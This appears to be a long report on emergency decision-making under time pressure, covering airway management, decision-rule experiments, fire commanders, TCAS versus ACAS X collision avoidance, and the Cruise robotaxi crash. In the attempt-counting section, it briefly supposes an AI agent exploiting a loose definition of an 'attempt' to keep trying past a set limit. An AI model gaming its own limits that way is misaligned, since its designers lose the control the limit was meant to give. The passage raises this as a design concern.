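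Orasanu distinguishes between misreading a situation and reading it correctly but choosing badly. Either error can lead a crew to persist with a plan. When the weather worsens gradually, no single change is large enough to make the crew reconsider. A crew that does notice may still underestimate the risk or give too much weight to arriving on time. A written limit helps most with gradual change, because the crew compares conditions with a fixed number instead of with conditions a minute ago. It helps less when the crew knows that conditions are past the limit and still wants to land.

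### Counts, spoken triggers and a second person

The Society's *Human Factors in Airway Management* (2026) gives similar reasons for delay in the operating theatre. Clinicians lose track of time, the number of attempts and the patient's oxygen level. They put off cutting into the neck partly because they expect things to work out, especially if they have never seen a case go badly wrong. Assistants may notice the problem but not know when to speak, or may not feel able to challenge a senior doctor.

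Counting attempts is the simplest remedy. It doesn't depend on anyone's confidence, but people have to agree on what counts as an attempt, which Madden and colleagues tell teams to do. A count also ignores how long each attempt takes. *Difficult Airway Management Algorithm in Emergency Medicine* (Sudrial, Birlouez and colleagues, 2010) describes a French emergency in which the team limited both the number and the length of attempts, abandoning each device after two failed attempts of no more than two minutes each. Several devices failed, including the backups, before a tube through the neck restored the patient's oxygen. The whole effort took 20 minutes.

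An agent can easily keep a perfect count of its attempts, so the designer has to choose the limit and define an attempt. If the care robot lifts a corner of the fire blanket and lays it down again, it could count this as a second attempt or as part of the first. An agent biased toward persisting could exploit a loose definition to keep trying past the limit.

Saying the trigger aloud makes it harder to move from one attempt to the next without deciding to. In older practice notes, the Society described announcing a failed attempt as a deliberate way to stop. The NAP4 reviewers thought it debatable whether the announcement mainly informs the assistant, the wider team or the anaesthetist who makes it. It probably helps the rest of the team most, because they can start preparing the next plan and will notice if the anaesthetist goes back to the old one.

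The third remedy gives another person a way to call for the next step. In its *DAS AirBite* (2026), the Society teaches four phrases of increasing force, known as CUSS. An assistant starts with "I am concerned", moves to "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue", and then tells the operator to stop. The assistant can also track the attempts and the time.

It remains unclear how much authority this gives the assistant. In their exercise for Plan D, Madden and colleagues leave trainees to discuss who may declare that the team can neither intubate nor oxygenate. A fixated anaesthetist can ignore an assistant who can only advise, but if anyone can force the next step, a frightened assistant could trigger an unnecessary cut. A reasonable compromise would let anyone order minor preparations, such as opening the neck kit, but require agreement or a written criterion before the cut.

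Adding people does not always help. The three anaesthetists in the Scottish inquiry all overlooked the same option, and some NAP4 patients suffered because each new arrival wanted to try the same procedure. A second person is more useful doing a separate job, such as watching the clock and the oxygen level, than acting as another operator. The same may be true of AI agents. A second copy of the care robot's model could misread the pan in the same way as the first, whereas a simple timer that can end the attempt would not depend on reading the pan.

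The effectiveness of these remedies in real emergencies is harder to establish. Madden and Dua, in *DAS 2025 Education Package*, report more than 31,000 downloads of the Society's training materials in the first two months, which indicates interest but doesn't measure whether fewer patients come to harm.

### The successes nobody records

Accident reports and audits start from bad outcomes, so they can show that persistence came before harm, but not how often persistence leads to it. NAP4's figures give an idea of how many cases such sources miss. Anaesthetists used a windpipe tube in 38% of 2.9 million cases a year, or about 1.1 million. The clinical reviews report some difficulty in 1% of intubations and complete failure in about one in 2,000 routine ones. At those rates, there would be around 11,000 difficult intubations and 550 failures a year, before allowing for the higher rates in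 emergencies.

Most of these patients never entered the audit because they came to no serious harm, and nobody knows how many attempts their anaesthetists made. Suppose ten patients a year suffer serious harm after five attempts. The risk is 5% if 200 patients a year have five attempts, but only 0.5% if 2,000 do. An audit would record the ten cases, but a designer would also need that total to calculate the best limit on attempts.

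The number of complications a study records also depends on how it defines them. *Major complications of airway management* (Cumberworth, Lewith and colleagues, 2022) used methods similar to NAP4's and recorded 17 serious complications in four hospitals in a year, far more per hospital than NAP4. However, eight of these were operations that staff cancelled after failing to manage the airway. Some of those cancellations may have been good decisions to stop, which a broader definition records as failures.

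Accident statistics have the same gap. Orasanu and Martin's 37 accidents came from the National Transportation Safety Board's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents* (1994), which included only major accidents in which investigators had cited the crew. The figure of 25 out of 37 therefore leaves out crews who made the same decision and landed safely. Successful cases are sometimes published, as the French one was, but doctors are more likely to write up a dramatic rescue than a routine case in which someone stopped after two attempts.

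Reviewers also know how each case ended, which makes the right moment to change plans look clearer than it was. For evidence of how doctors behaved, the NAP4 panel depended on what the reporting doctors had noticed about themselves and chosen to write down. Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot whose wife Elaine died after an airway emergency in 2005, wrote the foreword to NAP4. He says anaesthetists often tell him they would never have acted as her doctors did, but many of them do exactly that under the same pressures in a simulator. An instructor can record every simulator run, including the ones that go well.

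## Experiments on decisions under time pressure

Researchers can give many people the same decision in a simulator or laboratory and change only the time they have, and they can test decision rules the same way on a computer. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, ran ten rules under time limits to see which ones still produced good choices. They published the work in a journal in 1988, and it became a standard argument that people need quick rules when time is short.

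### Ten rules under a time limit

One of the choices that Payne and colleagues later gave to students shows how the rules differ. Each gamble pays one of four amounts, depending on which outcome occurs:

| Gamble | 69% chance | 20% chance | 7% chance | 4% chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.84 | $6.86 | $4.96 | $1.18 | $2.35 |
| B | $2.91 | $1.38 | $8.49 | $3.34 | $3.01 |
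| C | $6.85 | $8.04 | $0.54 | $1.07 | $6.42 |
| D | $8.47 | $1.00 | $0.71 | $0.72 | $6.12 |

Here, the weighted-additive rule multiplies each amount by its probability, adds up the results for each gamble and picks the gamble with the highest total, C. This maximises expected value. The lexicographic rule, which is closely related to take-the-best, compares the gambles only on the most probable outcome and picks D.

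Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, also starts with the most probable outcome, but it discards every gamble that pays less than a cutoff for that outcome. With a cutoff of $5, it discards A and B. C and D both pass, so the rule moves to the next most probable outcome, where D fails. That leaves C, the best gamble, after checking six of the sixteen amounts.

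Payne and colleagues scored each rule by how much of the possible improvement over a random choice it achieved:

Relative accuracy = (value of the rule's choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the weighted-additive choice − value of a random choice)

A random choice in the example is worth $4.47 on average, so the lexicographic rule scores (6.12 − 4.47) / (6.42 − 4.47), or about 0.85. Weighing scores 1 by definition if it has time to finish, and no other rule can score higher. The simulation therefore tests only the effect of time and leaves out the advantage simple rules can have when there are few records and the estimates are poor.

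To represent time, the researchers counted elementary steps such as reading a value, comparing two values or multiplying them, and assumed that every step takes equally long. Weighing needed an average of 28 steps for two options with two attributes each, and 400 for eight options with eight attributes. The researchers then stopped every rule after 150, 100 or 50 steps. A rule that had a best option so far returned it, while elimination by aspects picked at random from the options it had not yet discarded. These are the scores for problems with very unequal weights, where some options could be worse than another in every respect:

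| Rule | 150 steps | 100 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-additive | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Lexicographic | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Adding up values without weights | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Satisficing | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Weighing fell from first place to well behind three simpler rules. At 50 steps, elimination by aspects had the highest score or tied for it in three of the four kinds of problem. In the fourth, where the weights were similar, adding up the values without weights scored 0.72, compared with 0.49 for elimination by aspects and 0.28 for weighing. An agent would have to identify the kind of problem it faced to pick the right quick rule.

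Satisficing did badly even with unlimited time. It accepts the first option that passes every cutoff, and the simulation presented the options in no particular order. Klein's commanders started with the most typical action, which is usually reasonable, so their version of the rule should do better. How much better depends on how reliably they can use their experience to consider good options first.

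Weighing's accuracy collapsed partly because it finished one option before starting the next. If time had run out after gambles A and B, it would have picked B, with a relative accuracy of −0.75. A program could instead go through the outcomes from most to least probable and keep a running total for every gamble. If it had to stop after the first outcome, it would pick D, as the lexicographic rule does, and after the second it would pick C. None of the ten rules worked this way. Some of the quick rules' advantage may therefore come from looking at the most important information on every option first, which a maximiser can do too.

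The size of the problem also matters. Weighing takes six or seven steps per value, so 50 steps are enough for about seven values. A choice between the blanket and the lift, with two or three possible outcomes each, would just about fit within that limit.

### Students choosing between gambles

Payne and colleagues then had 16 students at Duke University each make 40 choices among four gambles, half with no time limit and half within 15 seconds. Each amount and probability was hidden behind a box on the screen that opened only while the mouse pointer was on it, so the researchers could record what the students looked at and in what order. At the end, each student played one of the chosen gambles for up to $9.99.

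Under the time limit, the students opened about 17 boxes per choice instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most probable outcome. They also compared gambles one outcome at a time a little more often, as in the lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects, but this shift was only borderline significant.

In the first half of the session, the time limit cut the students' relative accuracy from 0.63 to 0.33. In the second half, they scored 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it. Practice on twenty choices had apparently made up for the lost time. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, worked faster but didn't noticeably change their method. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then narrow what they look at, and switch to a different rule only if that isn't enough.

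*When time is money* covers decisions that have no fixed deadline but where delay makes the outcome worse, as in a fire. The lexicographic rule was very attractive in its simulations. In its experiments, people generally adapted to the losses from delay, though not always.

### How quickly people can weigh

The boxes may have made weighing look harder than it is. In *Multiple-reason decision making based on automatic processing*, Glöckner and Betsch argued that people switch to simple rules in such experiments because they have to uncover the information piece by piece, not because weighing is too hard for them. When people could see all the information, they could make weighted-additive choices extremely quickly.

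Newer experiments suggest that most people weigh several qualities even when they have only seconds to decide. In *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) asked 54 people to choose the better of two job candidates. Participants saw each candidate's scores on three, four or five qualities, knew how much each quality counted, and had three to five seconds to choose. They picked the candidate with the higher weighted average 84% of the time, typically in about 1.5 seconds. The researchers classed 63% to 69% of them as weighing the scores rather than using take-the-best, and the two groups were about equally fast. An earlier study, *Fast and effective* (2018), classed 59% as weighing, and found them more accurate and no slower.

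Atun and colleagues used response times to test whether these people only seemed to weigh the qualities. Someone who relied on a single quality each time, chosen at random in proportion to its weight, would make much the same pattern of choices. But that person should decide faster when the candidates differ sharply on individual qualities, even if their weighted averages are close. The researchers found no such effect, and nearly half of the apparent weighers also chose too accurately for the single-quality explanation to fit.

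Weighing became less common as the choice became more complex. When weighing and take-the-best favoured different candidates, people chose the one weighing favoured in 62% of choices with three qualities and 56% with five. The participants also had every score and weight in advance, far more information than a commander has at a fire.

A rule that uses less information is not always faster. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) taught people either take-the-best or tallying, which counts the clues on each side and ignores their importance. Participants then had two seconds to apply their rule to seven statistics about two countries. When the statistics appeared in random order with coloured ticks and crosses, tallying was faster, and people using take-the-best made many more mistakes. They had to search for the most important statistic, while people using tallying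 could see at a glance which country had more ticks. When the researchers listed the statistics by importance and replaced the colours with words, take-the-best did better.

Bobadilla-Suarez and Love's experiment shows that a designer can't judge a rule's speed by counting the facts it uses. It doesn't show which rule chooses better, because they measured only whether people followed their rule. There may also be no single best rule. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes an automated search for strategies that balance payoff against mental effort, and an experiment with more than 2,300 people. The search rediscovered both take-the-best and weighted addition.

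### Training commanders to state a plan

Choosing between gambles in a laboratory is very different from commanding at a house fire. In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey ran three experiments with British incident commanders, most of whom had years of experience, to test whether training could get them to plan explicitly before acting. Helmet-camera footage from 33 real incidents had already shown that commanders usually go straight from assessing a situation to acting, much as Klein's interviews suggested.

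Half the commanders received about an hour of standard training. The other half spent the hour learning to ask themselves three questions before acting: why they were doing this, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks. All of them then took charge of simulated incidents. The first two experiments, one in virtual reality and one on a training ground, used a house fire with a trapped child, a road collision, and a fire in a skip that spread to a shop. For the third, the researchers set fire to a disused building.

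The researchers coded the recordings as assessing, planning or acting, and counted what followed each assessment. They also timed the commanders' responses to unexpected events:

| Setting | Commanders | After assessing, standard training | After assessing, three questions | Average response time, standard / three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | Mostly acted | Mostly planned | 5.7 s / 4.5 s |
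| Training ground | 10 | Mostly acted | No clear preference | 2.6 s / 1.8 s |
| Live burn | 24 | Mostly acted | No clear preference | 1.5 s / 2.7 s |

The training had a large effect on planning in all three settings. In virtual reality and at the live burn, commanders who had learned the questions also talked much more often about how the incident might develop.

None of the differences in response time was statistically significant, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey conclude that the questions did not generally slow commanders down. But with only 24 people at the live burn, the figures are compatible with a slowdown of up to about two and a half seconds. That is about the longest average thinking time that was worthwhile for the robot at the burning pan when a later lift still had a 90% chance of success.

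Commanders in the virtual house fire faced an urgent goal conflict when the temperature rose rapidly, a sign that the room could burst into flames, while someone inside still needed rescuing. The researchers timed the responses but did not judge whether commanders chose well in any of the experiments. They also acknowledge that commanders may plan silently at real incidents. If so, the training may have changed what commanders said more than how they thought.

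Saying it aloud could still help the crew, as it does when an anaesthetist announces a failed attempt. Commanders least often mentioned the question closest to expected utility, which compares benefits with risks. In virtual reality, commanders who had learned the questions mentioned goals about 16 times on average, expected results about nine times, and benefits and risks about twice.

### Departing from procedure

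British fire commanders normally follow standard procedures, but guidance gives them "operational discretion" to depart from those procedures to save a life, to stop an incident from escalating, or when doing nothing might lead other people to put themselves in danger. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* (Butler, Bowers and colleagues, 2021) tested whether 43 commanders used this discretion when the guidance allowed it.

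Each commander led two simulated incidents lasting about half an hour. In one, five children had fallen into a remote sinkhole. The procedure was to bring in a specialist rope-rescue team, but a commander who used discretion might send a firefighter down earlier with equipment that could lower people but not raise them. The other was a contained fire in a high-rise flat, with little danger to anyone. The procedure required one crew to fight the fire and a second to protect the first crew's escape route. Using discretion meant sending in the first crew alone.

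The guidance allowed commanders to use discretion at the sinkhole but not at the flat fire. Only ten used it at the sinkhole, while 23 used it at the flat fire. Five of them used it at both incidents, five only at the sinkhole and 18 only at the flat fire. Another 15 used it at neither.

Butler and colleagues suggest that stress is the reason. Laboratory studies have found that stressed people deliberate less and rely more on habits and rules, and a threat to life is stressful as well as being one of the conditions for using discretion. In blood samples taken before and after each exercise, white blood cells reacted less strongly after the sinkhole, a sign of recent stress, but not after the flat fire. The commanders' own ratings differed less, ending at 6.6 out of 10 for the sinkhole and 6.2 for the flat.

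Using discretion also seemed less dangerous at the flat, where it meant taking a shortcut, than at the sinkhole, where it could leave a firefighter trapped with the children. A commander who weighed the risks calmly might still have waited for the specialists, since the guidance permits a departure from procedure but doesn't require one. Departing from procedure doesn't prove that a commander deliberated either, because sending in a single crew could be a habit from many small fires. So the experiment is good evidence that commanders did not use discretion as the guidance intends, but weaker evidence that stress prevented them from thinking.

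If a designer gives the care robot a set procedure and a list of exceptions, the robot may stick to the procedure when a life depends on leaving it, or it may treat an ordinary situation as an exception. Tests that include only real emergencies would miss the second mistake, which 23 of the 43 commanders made.

### Limits that machines don't share

The students needed about half a second to read each box. A computer can do all 400 steps of the largest simulated problem in far less than a thousandth of a second if the numbers are already in its memory. A limit of 50 steps is therefore unrealistic for the care robot's arithmetic, and the finding that weighing fails under such a limit is little reason for the robot to avoid weighing.

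The robot may still be slow to get the numbers it needs. If it has to turn its camera from the pan to the patient and then to the door, each look takes time, so it should start with whatever is most likely to change its decision. An agent that reasons in words also takes time to produce them. For both, the order in which they search matters more than how fast they calculate.

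## Hand-written rules and optimised logic in aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers have applied both methods to the same emergency, in which two aircraft are less than a minute from colliding. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry, follows rules that experts wrote by hand. Its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses a table that a computer calculated to minimise expected cost. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, chooses from the same instructions as TCAS, so researchers can run both on identical encounters.

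Each system tracks nearby aircraft and warns the pilots about traffic. If a collision seems likely, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend, level off or limit their vertical speed. An unnecessary advisory distracts the crew, may send the aircraft towards a third one, and gives pilots a reason to distrust the next warning. The designer has to weigh the protection advisories give against these harms.

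### The rules in TCAS

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a simplified version of the rules:

1. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close to each other, it prepares an advisory.
2. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation.
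3. It projects the advisories in that direction and picks the weakest one that leaves enough separation, for example 400 feet.

Further rules cover when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. Unlike Klein's fire commanders, TCAS compares several options by forecasting their results. Comparing TCAS with optimised logic therefore means comparing two engineered systems, which provides little evidence about human intuition.

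Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply. But engineers find its rules hard to change. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) says that TCAS contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". The latest version took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a few changes.

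### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS were converging over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The second crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided.

Both instructions to the first crew were meant to prevent a collision. Ranking TCAS above the controller, or the reverse, would have resolved the conflict only if everyone had used the same ranking. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS could still have prevented the collision by detecting that the first crew wasn't complying and instructing the second to climb. Its rules didn't allow that reversal. Engineers later added a rule for this situation, but the accident had exposed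 a wider weakness in planning around one assumed response.

### From costs to a table

ACAS X is based on a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. For vertical advisories, the state consists of the height difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The possible actions are to issue one of the advisories or none. The model also includes the probabilities of changes in the state and a penalty for each undesirable event.

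A near collision has a very large cost. Issuing an alert, strengthening it and reversing it have smaller costs, and ending an alert earns a small reward. The expected cost of an advisory is:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′, if a in s) × min C(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in state s, and s′ is a possible state one second later. The last term is the lowest expected cost from s′ onwards. Dynamic programming solves the equation by working backwards from the moment of potential collision, as in the calculation for the blanket, extinguisher and lift.

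Suppose we assign invented penalties of 1,000 to a near collision, 10 to an alert and 30 to a reversal. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the other aircraft is equally likely to drift up or down in the next few seconds. If ACAS X issues a climb alert now, it will have to reverse it half the time. The risk of a near collision is 2% with a reversal and 0.1% without one, so the expected penalty is 10 + 0.5 × (30 + 20) + 0.5 × 1 = 35.5. If it waits and then picks the right direction, with a 0.5% risk, the expected penalty is 10 + 5 = 15. Waiting is better unless the delay raises the risk above about 2.6%.

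The optimised policy delays some alerts when the aircraft are at nearly the same height. TCAS has no such delay, and the difference surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Computing the table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012, although there were more possible sequences of events than particles in the universe.

In flight, ACAS X uses this precomputed policy once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it weights several possible states by their probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft is above and a 30% chance that it is below. If descending carries a penalty of 12 in the first case and 40 in the second, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 40 = 20.4. ACAS X compares this with the other advisories and issues the one with the lowest expected penalty.

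Some hand-written logic remains. Designers add penalties during the lookup to prevent descents close to the ground and to stop two aircraft from choosing the same direction. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, counts 362 algorithms in the ACAS Xa specification, in addition to the lookup table.

### Fewer near collisions and fewer alerts

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) compares the two systems on millions of simulated encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones from 21 busy areas around airports. The simulated encounters, generated from a model based on nine months of US radar data, were used to measure safety. The recorded ones showed how often each system would disturb normal traffic.

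The main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near collision meant two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

| Near collisions, as a share of those expected with no system | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by the system's own advice | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Not prevented by the system | 1.90% | 0.67% |
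| Total reported | 3.60% | 1.48% |

For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without either system, about 36 would happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. ACAS X also issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts, which require a climb or descent. The paper reports the fall in total alerts as 59% in the abstract and summary table, but 50% in the body.

Both figures may make ACAS X look better than it is, because the recordings covered only encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert and left out those in which only ACAS X would have done so. The team also used these recordings to adjust ACAS X, so the recordings weren't an independent test.

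### Mild advisories first

ACAS X, the optimised system, also strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS. It weakened a climb or descent to a level-off only 14 times, compared with more than 9,200 times for TCAS. Although the TCAS rules are meant to select the weakest adequate advisory, TCAS often began with a disruptive one and relaxed it later.

ACAS X starts with a mild advisory because it gives a larger penalty to advisories that demand a larger change in vertical speed. Strengthening an advisory adds a further penalty, but only if it turns out to be necessary. A weak advisory is therefore the better start whenever a stronger one is likely to work a few seconds later. The designers chose penalties that favour starting mildly, so they didn't have to write it as a rule.

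### Nine rounds of tuning

The team needed nine rounds of adjustments over fifteen months. In each round, they simulated the encounters, listed the behaviour they disliked, changed the costs and computed a new table. Every version was substantially safer than TCAS, so collision risk alone would not have justified most of this work. The team wanted advice that pilots would trust and that fitted normal air traffic.

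The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to prevent the near collision. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite, which in effect allowed only one. The final version made about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

Early versions also issued fewer alerts overall but more disruptive instructions to climb or descend, so the team raised the general penalty for an alert and added the penalty for changes in vertical speed. Another problem was advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which can be safest but looks wrong to a pilot who is told to climb towards traffic. The first version gave such advice 54% more often than TCAS, and the last gave it 53% less often.

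Experts therefore still shaped the behaviour, by setting penalties and examining the results. This made their trade-offs easier to revise than the old rules, but they had to decide for themselves how many unnecessary alerts were as bad as one near collision.

### What formal verification found

Simulated encounters can miss rare sequences of events. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) instead uses model checking, which examines every state of a mathematical model. The paper covers an early version of ACAS X, so its findings don't necessarily apply to the current one.

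In the model, a pilot who has received a first advisory has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow it, so about 16% of pilots would still not have responded after ten seconds. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision was about 7 in 10,000. If pilots always responded at once, the highest probability was 2.3 in 100 million, so most of the remaining danger came from slow responses.

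The researchers also found states in which a near collision was likely but the system gave no advisory. With both aircraft level and less than 100 feet apart vertically, this happened in roughly the last 12 seconds. Each alert carries a penalty, and in the model, a pilot had little chance of responding in time. From any starting state, the probability of reaching such a state was at most 0.3%. To warn pilots even then, a designer would have to change the penalties or add a rule.

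Another odd sequence was an alert that stopped and then returned in the opposite direction. The researchers suspected that the penalties encouraged this, because ending one alert and starting another was penalised less than reversing an alert directly. The system could avoid the reversal penalty while still confusing the pilot.

A more precise calculation could also reduce safety. When the researchers divided heights and speeds into finer steps but kept the same penalties for collisions and alerts, the new tables gave fewer alerts and more near collisions. The penalties had been chosen by intuition, and on the finer grid a different balance of alerts and collisions gave the lowest total penalty. The researchers therefore recommended setting targets for collisions and alerts, then searching for penalties that meet them.

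### Tests by other organisations

European evaluators found a smaller safety advantage. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. ACAS Xa improved safety over the latest TCAS by 16% to 24% when pilots complied and by about 47% when one pilot didn't.

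The study also found that ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS. Its recorded encounters included cases in which either system would have alerted, so it avoided the selection problem in the American recordings. TCAS did slightly better in some situations, including encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa also failed more often than TCAS to give a traffic warning at least five seconds before an advisory. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa.

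Stroeve, at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, questioned a shortcut in the usual tests. Evaluators simulated each encounter with perfect altimeters and adjusted the final separation for altimeter error afterwards. In reality, an error can change the advice itself. When Stroeve put the errors into the simulation, the estimated probability of a near collision rose as follows:

| Encounters with | Rise for TCAS | Rise for ACAS Xa |
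|---|---|---|
| Horizontal turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to tests that used the shortcut. That would be a version of the optimizer's curse in which the favourable errors come from the test. But the table shows proportional increases, not total risk. Before adding sensor errors and variation between pilots, Stroeve found ACAS Xa considerably safer than TCAS in these kinds of encounter.

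Pilot behaviour made a much larger difference than the choice of system, and a good policy can fail if the response is too slow. In one simulated encounter, a pilot who ignored ACAS Xa passed 450 feet from the other aircraft. When the same pilot complied slowly, the response to the first advisory began just as the system reversed it, and the aircraft nearly collided.

### Slow adoption

*Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the system, projected that more than 30,000 aircraft would eventually carry ACAS Xa. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, but by September 2023 nobody had applied for certification under it, according to Maggard's FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023). European rules did not yet allow ACAS Xa.

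The FAA now permits ACAS Xa alongside three versions of TCAS, and its *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives operators guidance on using them. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, drafted rules to allow either system. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the mandated system. Unmanned Airspace reports that US radar standards effective from February 2026 support ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones.

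Permission to install a system doesn't mean airlines have installed it. All the safety comparisons above come from simulations, and near collisions are too rare for test flights to replace those simulations. Years of airline service would provide a better check on how pilots respond.

### Limits of the comparison

Aircraft collision avoidance suits this method unusually well because the action list is short, the danger has a measurable definition, and there are extensive radar records of how aircraft move. Even so, the designers left out some situations. The 2012 version of ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because its model didn't include these approaches. The team later built a separate table for them.

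A care robot's table would leave out many more facts like this, such as the oxygen bottle beside the bed. Adding every relevant fact would make the table too large. The early version that von Essen and Giannakopoulou studied had about 4.8 million states, with 21 levels each for the height difference and the two vertical speeds. Three more variables with 21 levels each would raise this to about 45 billion.

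ACAS Xu already runs into this limit. Its designers optimised vertical and horizontal manoeuvres separately because they considered the combined problem too large to solve. In some of Stroeve's simulations, drones following its guidance for keeping a safe distance kept pushing each other off course and did not reach their destinations, even though each adjustment made sense at the time.

Conflicts between several protective goals are harder still. When two other aircraft are close, ACAS X calculates the expected cost of each action for each aircraft separately, then picks the action whose higher cost is lowest. Suppose climbing costs 9 for the aircraft above and 1 for the one below, descending costs 1 and 9, and staying level costs 6 for each. ACAS X stays level, because 6 is lower than 9. Adding the costs would instead favour climbing or descending, which each total 10, over staying level,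 which totals 12. Even here, where every goal is to avoid a collision, the designers used a simple rule to combine the separate calculations.

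## Robotaxis that pulled over, stopped or asked for help

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so ACAS X always has to find a way to keep flying, but a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel, can stop when it is in trouble. Its designers still have to decide where it should stop and whether it should wait for a person before it moves again. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, moved when it should have stayed where it was. In 2025, dozens of cars run by Waymo, which began as a Google project, stood still and blocked the city's streets.

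### Stopping safely and asking a person

When a vehicle cannot go on, the usual fallback is to reach a safe state called a minimal risk condition. The name is misleading because the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the industry's standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the document that defines the term disclaims any role in safety.

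Cruise ranked its cars' faults on five levels, and the fallback got simpler as the car became less able to drive. With a mild fault, the car finished its shift or its trip. At the third level it pulled over. At the fourth it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, and at the fifth it stopped quickly in its own lane.

A stop in a traffic lane can therefore count as a minimal risk condition. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. He writes that a car that pauses in live traffic to wait for help, in a way no human driver would, arguably doesn't belong in the class of cars that can operate without a human driver.

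The other fallback is remote assistance, in which a car escalates to staff in an operations centre, who answer its request for advice but don't drive it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its staff don't watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

### The Cruise collision

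On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a San Francisco street against the signal. She passed in front of a Cruise car with no passengers and paused in the next lane, where a Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise (2024) later released two investigations that it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's own records:

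| Seconds from first contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends its first braking command |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
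| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a fault response |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Investigators disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman emphasizes Exponent's other finding that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking when she landed in its lane. He also notes that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing in front of it, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time.

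The second movement is less disputed. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

### Which rule fired, and why

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over based on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side collision, which called for the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

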